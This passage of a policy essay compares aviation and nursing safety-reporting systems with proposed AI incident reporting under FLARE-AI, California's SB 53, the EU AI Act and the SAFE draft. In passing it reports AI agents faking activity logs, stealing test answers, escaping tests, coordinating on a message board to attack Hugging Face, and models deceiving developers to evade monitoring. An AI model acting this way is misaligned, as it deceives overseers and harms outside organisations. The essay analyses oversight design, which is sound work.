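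Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of a model and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

With FLARE-AI, the researcher would fill in as few as six required fields and choose which developers, security agencies and databases should receive her report. She would first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves images of child sexual abuse. If it involves such images, the system directs her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

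FLARE-AI is at an early stage of adoption. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and published a working demonstration. Several organisations have committed to connecting to FLARE-AI, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so it has no equivalent of NASA's analysts, who phone pilots and look for patterns.

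### What business customers can demand

A business that uses AI heavily may have a contract, detailed records and enough spending to make a supplier listen. Records mattered most in a spring 2026 dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that the tool had shifted from studying a problem first to editing code first, according to InfoQ (2026).

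Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool forget its earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- On 16 April it told the model to write shorter answers, which made its code worse.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because its staff used different versions of the tool. The company had fixed all three by 20 April, and credited users who had sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. It also promised wider tests for changes to the model's instructions, more gradual releases, and more use of the public version by its staff. It did not confirm everything in Laurenzo's analysis.

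A technology executive quoted by LeadDev noted that the explanation for the faults in Claude Code came about seven weeks after the first change. OpenAI had acted on GPT-4o's flattery within days, but that problem was obvious to anyone. The Claude Code faults affected different users at different times, and the complaints initially looked like normal variation.

The dispute was mainly about quality, although Fortune (2026) reports that cybersecurity professionals warned of potentially dangerous code. Clear public examples of a business customer winning a stricter safety practice are hard to find, though some customers may have done so in private contracts.

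The Pentagon's demands show that buying power can also weaken safety limits. After Anthropic refused to drop its conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI made its own deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the Pentagon may use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI keeps control of its technical safeguards and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But the contract bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control.

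Ordinary customers then put opposing pressure on OpenAI. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure that included people who had only shared boycott messages (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a day, according to Sensor Tower, an analytics firm cited in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance in the US*.

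On 2 March 2026, days after announcing its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI published additional wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This is the best evidence that customers can change an AI company's safety terms, but employees had objected too, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whose objections had more influence. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for dispute over whether the ban covers information the Pentagon collects while pursuing some other purpose.

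### Why scattered users seldom organise

If a faulty update wastes ten minutes for each of 50 million users, they lose more than eight million hours in total, but Olson's theory predicts that most of them will leave the complaining to someone else. They also have no union that could take up safety as a by-product of its other work.

The #keep4o campaign overcame this because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from many people on the same day, and some of them felt the loss intensely. A small core did much of the campaigning, and accounts averaged about ten posts each. In November 2026, when OpenAI announced the retirement of an older voice feature, users began a similar petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). Users have no such shared moment to organise around when a fault develops slowly or mainly hurts other people.

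How easily users can leave also matters. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", or leaving an organisation, from "voice", or trying to change it. Lai argues that #keep4o supporters had only voice, because they believed no other company could supply the companion they had lost. QuitGPT's supporters could switch to a rival chatbot, so their campaign needed little organisation. But a user who leaves no longer sees the faults in later versions.

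Exposure to harm gives users a less reliable motive for caution than it gives pilots. A pilot has no reason to like a fault that could kill him, but a user may enjoy a conversation in which a chatbot flatters them into a bad decision. Most users can complain without risking their jobs, although nurses and others who use AI at work may not be able to, and people who test safeguards can lose their accounts.

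Individual users have almost no standing. OpenAI answered the #keep4o campaigners but did not have to, and they had no right to see its evidence about emotional reliance or to take part in the decision. Software developers who pay for direct access to GPT-4o can use it until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), eleven months after it disappeared from ChatGPT. The largest customers can get much more. The Pentagon, for example, plans a working group in which its officials will meet leaders of the main AI companies.

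## What an AI reporting and representation system would need

An American airline pilot can report a fault to NASA, her union helps decide how her airline handles a mistake, and the union's experts can join the investigation after a crash. No group that works with AI has anything comparable. The table compares the cases by how much failures hurt the operators themselves, and by the operators' knowledge, protections and standing.

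| | Exposure | Knowledge | Protection | Standing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilots reporting to NASA** | Aboard the aircraft, with a licence to lose | Their own errors, misleading charts | Confidentiality, waiver of fines and suspensions | Unions helped settle the terms | Over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts |
| **Pilots using airline committees** | The same | The same | Limits on punishment by the FAA and the airline | A seat, and a recorded reason if the airline refuses a change | About 45,000 reports in 2009 from all staff, but disputes halted several programmes |
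| **Pilots on crew size, 1981** | Aboard the aircraft | Workload, which is hard to measure | A union | A hearing before a presidential task force | Lost, and flying kept getting safer |
| **Controllers on STARS, 1997** | Not aboard | Windows that hid aircraft | A union | Advisory until Congress took an interest | The FAA agreed to fix the display |
| **Nurses on needles** | Infection | Which device caused an injury | A confidential injury log | Employers must ask staff | Injuries fell by about 38 per cent in 2001 |
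| **Nurses on staffing** | Overwork | Heavy workloads, but not the safe number | A union | A say while the state set limits | Limits since 2004, with disputed benefits for patients |
| **Hospital staff reporting harm** | Blame, rarely prosecution | Falls, but often not infections | Legal privilege for some reports | Little feedback | Staff reported 14 per cent of harmful events in a 2008 sample |
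| **Anaesthetists** | Malpractice premiums | Patterns in insurance claims | Claims already closed | Their own society sets standards | Deaths fell, by a disputed amount |
| **Nurses using AI** | Blame at work | False and late alerts, but few of the misses | Clauses in some contracts | Half the seats on Kaiser's advisory task force | Too early to tell |
| **AI company staff** | Jobs and shares | Unreleased models | A narrow state law, broader EU rules | Monthly updates for some staff in California | Much attention, few concessions |
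| **Heavy users** | Varies, and some enjoy the fault | Changes in a model's behaviour | Little needed, except by people who test safeguards | Almost none | OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within days, but later retired GPT-4o despite protests |

Operators' personal exposure to danger explains these results less well than expected. Pilots lost in 1981 even though their own lives were at stake, while controllers, who were safe on the ground, got their display changed. The complaints that succeeded were mostly ones an outsider could check, such as a display window covering an aircraft or a chatbot praising a terrible idea. These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so they can suggest what an AI reporting and representation system would need but cannot prove that any one part is essential.

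### Incident reports that companies must file

California's SB 53, which protects some AI whistleblowers, also makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes injury or death.
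- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to the state only needs to include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

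Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use to submit reports. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. The public cannot obtain either kind through a records request. From 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature a yearly summary with names removed.

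The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the law. A state official told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained why it might not in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth has several conditions, including deception and a demonstrated increase in the risk of catastrophe. METR later found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception, but it is still arguable whether stealing test answers demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

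Arnold and Llerena point out that a state often needs the facts in a report before it can tell whether a model deceived its developer. They want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and agencies to have the power to demand details. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Singer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Trust but Verify* that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

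The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include violations of rights as well as threats to safety, to national authorities. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* covers the draft guidance on reporting issued in September 2025. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Under the amendments that postponed the rules, the European Commission's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and will receive some incident reports directly (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

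### Public databases and plans for a voluntary hub

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC or the AI Vulnerability Database, which filter submissions and publish the results. Wei and Heim (2025) conclude in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that these databases lack industry and government backing, and often lack the detail engineers would need to prevent a repeat.

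The OECD runs a monitor that searches the news for AI incidents. It has an entry on the dispute over the nurses Montefiore laid off, which journalists covered. A hospital alert that quietly fails to flag patients is much less likely to make the news.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has published a proposal for Congress to create a reporting system that would help agencies spot patterns before harm became widespread. Bills introduced in 2024 proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, establish or explore voluntary reporting. A federal advisory committee had recommended a system modelled on the one for reporting side effects of medicines. None of these plans had produced a working system when Wei and Heim surveyed them in July 2025. A voluntary system would be most useful for near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

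### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members when Cybersecurity Dive covered the proposal, although their models had recently escaped from tests and hacked other companies.

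Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would have to report any case in which an AI system entered someone else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so. They would also have to report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying it had believed the target was a simulation.

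Members would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90. They would also preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, a record of its steps, the tools it used, and its permissions and passwords.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation reporting system and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. This mixes up two institutions, because NASA's analysts read pilots' written reports and are not allowed to investigate, while the NTSB examines flight recorders after accidents. SAFE would collect the kind of evidence the NTSB uses, but without an independent investigator's powers. Its logs could show what an agent did, but a person would have to report that a manager had skipped a safety test.

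The draft has no safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. The court order to release Comair's confidential reports suggests that this is a risk. The foundation's announcement also does not mention protection for employees who contact SAFE without their employer's approval.

Governments could take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA, objects that no public body plays NASA's role in SAFE. He wants public institutions involved before a trial phase settles what counts as an incident. He compares SAFE to the private management of internet names, which in his view took about twenty years to gain international legitimacy. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presents SAFE as a request for comments,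 so its terms could still change.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and railways, and identified seven choices that designers of such systems must make. The table applies their scheme to three systems.

| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation system | SB 53 | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of each | Learning |
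| **Who reports to whom** | Workers, companies, users or others, to a company, government or independent body | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers and the public to a state office | Member organisations to an industry exchange |
| **Type of incident** | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security | Mainly security |
| **How close to harm** | A hazard, a situation that exposes it, a near miss or actual harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm | Breaches and some near misses |
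| **Compulsion** | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Binding on those that join |
| **Reporter's identity** | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| **What follows** | Sharing, publication, audit or enforcement | Alerts and a public database | A yearly summary and possible referral | Shared advice and some public reports |

Few systems combine learning with accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting candidly. Wei and Heim therefore suggest building a separate system for each goal.

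Compulsory reporting of serious events can work if the rules leave few loopholes. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

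Voluntary reporting is harder to copy. The federal railway regulator set up a system like the pilots' and hired NASA to run it, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may be no more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and guard technical details, and almost none has a union to help run joint committees.

But the railway system depended on companies joining, whereas a pilot can send a report to NASA whether or not her airline approves. An AI hub could avoid that dependence by taking reports directly from individuals.

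### One silent alert and three ways to report it

A nurse on a cancer ward might notice that the sepsis alert did not go off for three chemotherapy patients who turned out to have sepsis. The model may be missing the signs because chemotherapy can lower the white blood cell count, which often rises when other patients have an infection. But three cases are weak evidence that the alert works worse for chemotherapy patients. If it misses two in three sepsis cases overall, as Epic's first model did in Michigan, it would miss three in a row by chance about 30 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

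The nurse first goes to the hospital's IT helpdesk. People usually complain to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. A helpdesk technician confirms that the software is running and closes the ticket. The supplier may never hear about the problem, and nobody has to tell the nurse whether chemotherapy patients are at risk. At Kaiser, her union could raise the matter with the joint task force, which can only advise.

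In a NASA-style channel, her report would go to an analyst who understands hospital software. The analyst phones her to ask which version was running and what threshold the hospital had chosen. The analyst removes her name and the hospital's but keeps the product's name and version, then finds similar reports from two other states. The channel alerts the supplier and other hospitals, and publishes a short account that nurses elsewhere can read.

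An analyst cannot tell from reports how often an alert fails, because nurses seldom report alerts that worked. The supplier can ignore a message about the alert. Nurses also need a reason to report, and the NASA system for veterans' hospitals largely failed to give hospital staff one.

An event review committee would bring together a hospital manager, a nurses' representative and an inspector from a health regulator. It would be most useful in cases where the nurse herself had made a mistake, perhaps by taking the silence as reassurance and calling the doctor late. The committee could accept that as an honest error and arrange training instead of discipline.

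The committee could also ask for the hospital's totals. Suppose that last year the alert caught 2 of 40 chemotherapy patients with sepsis (5 per cent) and 78 of 200 other patients with sepsis (39 per cent). That gap is much too wide to attribute to chance. The hospital would then have to accept the committee's recommendation or record its reason for refusing. But the supplier has no seat on the committee and no duty to respond to it, and other hospitals learn nothing unless the committee shares its findings.

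The nurse therefore needs both the channel and the committee. The channel can link her three patients to cases in other states, and the committee can get the figures that show whether the pattern is real.

### What the system would have to include

The national channel needs a host with technical staff, no power to punish and no commercial interest. NASA's reporting office and NIST are possible hosts, since neither regulates AI companies. NASA's office already offers its service to hospitals, and the 2024 bills favoured NIST. SAFE promises that no single company or industry segment would control its findings, but its members would still judge incidents at their customers, suppliers and rivals.

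Immunity should go to the person who reports, not the company. If a nurse reported an honest mistake, her employer and licensing board would waive penalties, except in cases of recklessness, crime or deliberate harm. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report could not be used in court.

An engineer at an AI company mainly needs protection from dismissal, even when the danger she reports breaks no law. Legislators would have to extend SB 53 to protect her reports to the system's host, and her confidentiality agreement should not cover those reports. Outside researchers need a safe harbour for good-faith testing, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends.

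The company would still be liable for the fault. As under American patient safety law, a patient's lawyer could not obtain the nurse's report but could use the software's logs.

Accascina's rule for publication is "reports confidential, lessons public". This rule is harder to follow in AI than in aviation. NASA can name the type of aircraft without identifying the airline, because many airlines fly the same type. Naming an AI model usually identifies its developer, and if the model is unreleased, only a dozen engineers may know about the fault, so publishing the case could expose the person who reported it. The host could publish a hospital nurse's case quickly with the product's name, but might have to delay an engineer's case or combine it with others.

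Someone must also be required to reply. The supplier and the hospital could each have 60 days to say what they had changed or why they disagreed, and the host would publish their answers. NASA's first reports similarly printed the FAA's replies beside the alerts. A company could still reject a mistaken complaint, but its refusal would be on record for the next nurse who saw the same problem.

Serious events need an investigator whose scope the company cannot set. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had detected irregularities in May. Mission Local reports that the two organisations also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. A public investigator could demand the missing records and let operators take part on the terms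 the NTSB gives pilots' unions.

Operators also need to take part when officials write the rules, preferably before anyone builds the product. Controllers found the faults in STARS only after the FAA had signed the contract. California offers an early opportunity. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The law does not mention employees, nurses or users, but the department can consider input from others too.

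Finally, the system would need secure funding. The centre that tracked needle injuries relied partly on grants from device makers and closed when it ran out of funds. Large developers would find it harder to withdraw a levy set by law and paid to the government. The veterans' reporting system cost about $1.8 million a year. A levy of 0.01 per cent on the revenue of one company with $20 billion in annual sales would raise $2 million, though a busier system with its own investigators would cost much more.

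### Objections

One worry is that companies would report to gain immunity. A reader of Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would ever offer AI companies immunity. The reader also noted that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, while nobody has a comparable view of AI.

Immunity is worth roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance that a regulator would have found out anyway. If the fine is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, immunity is worth $500,000 to a company, which may be less than the bad publicity would cost. A company that expects to be discovered next week would gain far more from immunity by confessing today. Corporate immunity would therefore attract reports of events that were about to be discovered anyway, from which the public would learn least. It makes more sense to require companies to report serious events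 and to penalise those that don't.

That approach also has a drawback, because companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records. The law would need to make them preserve evidence, and SAFE's list is a good start.

Trade secrets are a good reason for the host to edit a report before publishing it, but a weak reason to keep the report from the host. The nurse's account of three patients contains no trade secrets. Manufacturers have also used confidentiality to hide dangerous products, and Wei and Heim cite court orders and settlements that kept defects from the public. A company could mark the passages it considers secret, but the host should decide what to remove.

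AI also has no equivalent of the FAA, which both licenses pilots and regulates airlines. A state board could agree to protect nurses' licences, but most AI engineers and users have no licence, so their protection has to come from employment law and companies' terms of use.

The lack of a single regulator is easier to work around. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and other incidents, and passes each to the agency responsible. An AI hub could do the same with reports from hospitals, banks and schools. FLARE-AI, the AI flaw-reporting form, is meant to route reports this way, but at its launch in July 2026 it could deliver them to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Without a common entry point, AI reporting could end up like cybersecurity reporting,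 where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates.

Capture is harder to prevent. Wei and Heim warn that close cooperation like aviation's could raise this concern in AI. In El Paso, all three members of an airline committee agreed to forgive pilots after a fatal accident. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the operators' seat. Such competition matters particularly at AI companies, because employees who own shares should not be the only people representing safety. Published replies would help outsiders notice a committee that always sided with the company, but a committee could still suppress a problem before the host learned of it.

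Finally, AI agents may replace the operators. If an agent reads the sepsis scores and decides which patients need a doctor, there may be no nurse to notice that one group never gets an alert. An agent could file reports at any hour, but if it uses the same model as the alert, it may miss the same patients. A hospital also can't rely on agents to report one another. In the OpenAI breach, around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

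Logs would have to be stored where the agents could not alter them, and people would still have to look for what was missing from the logs. A hospital could ask nurses to examine a random sample of patients for whom no alert had sounded, including enough chemotherapy patients to reveal a gap in the alerts for that group.
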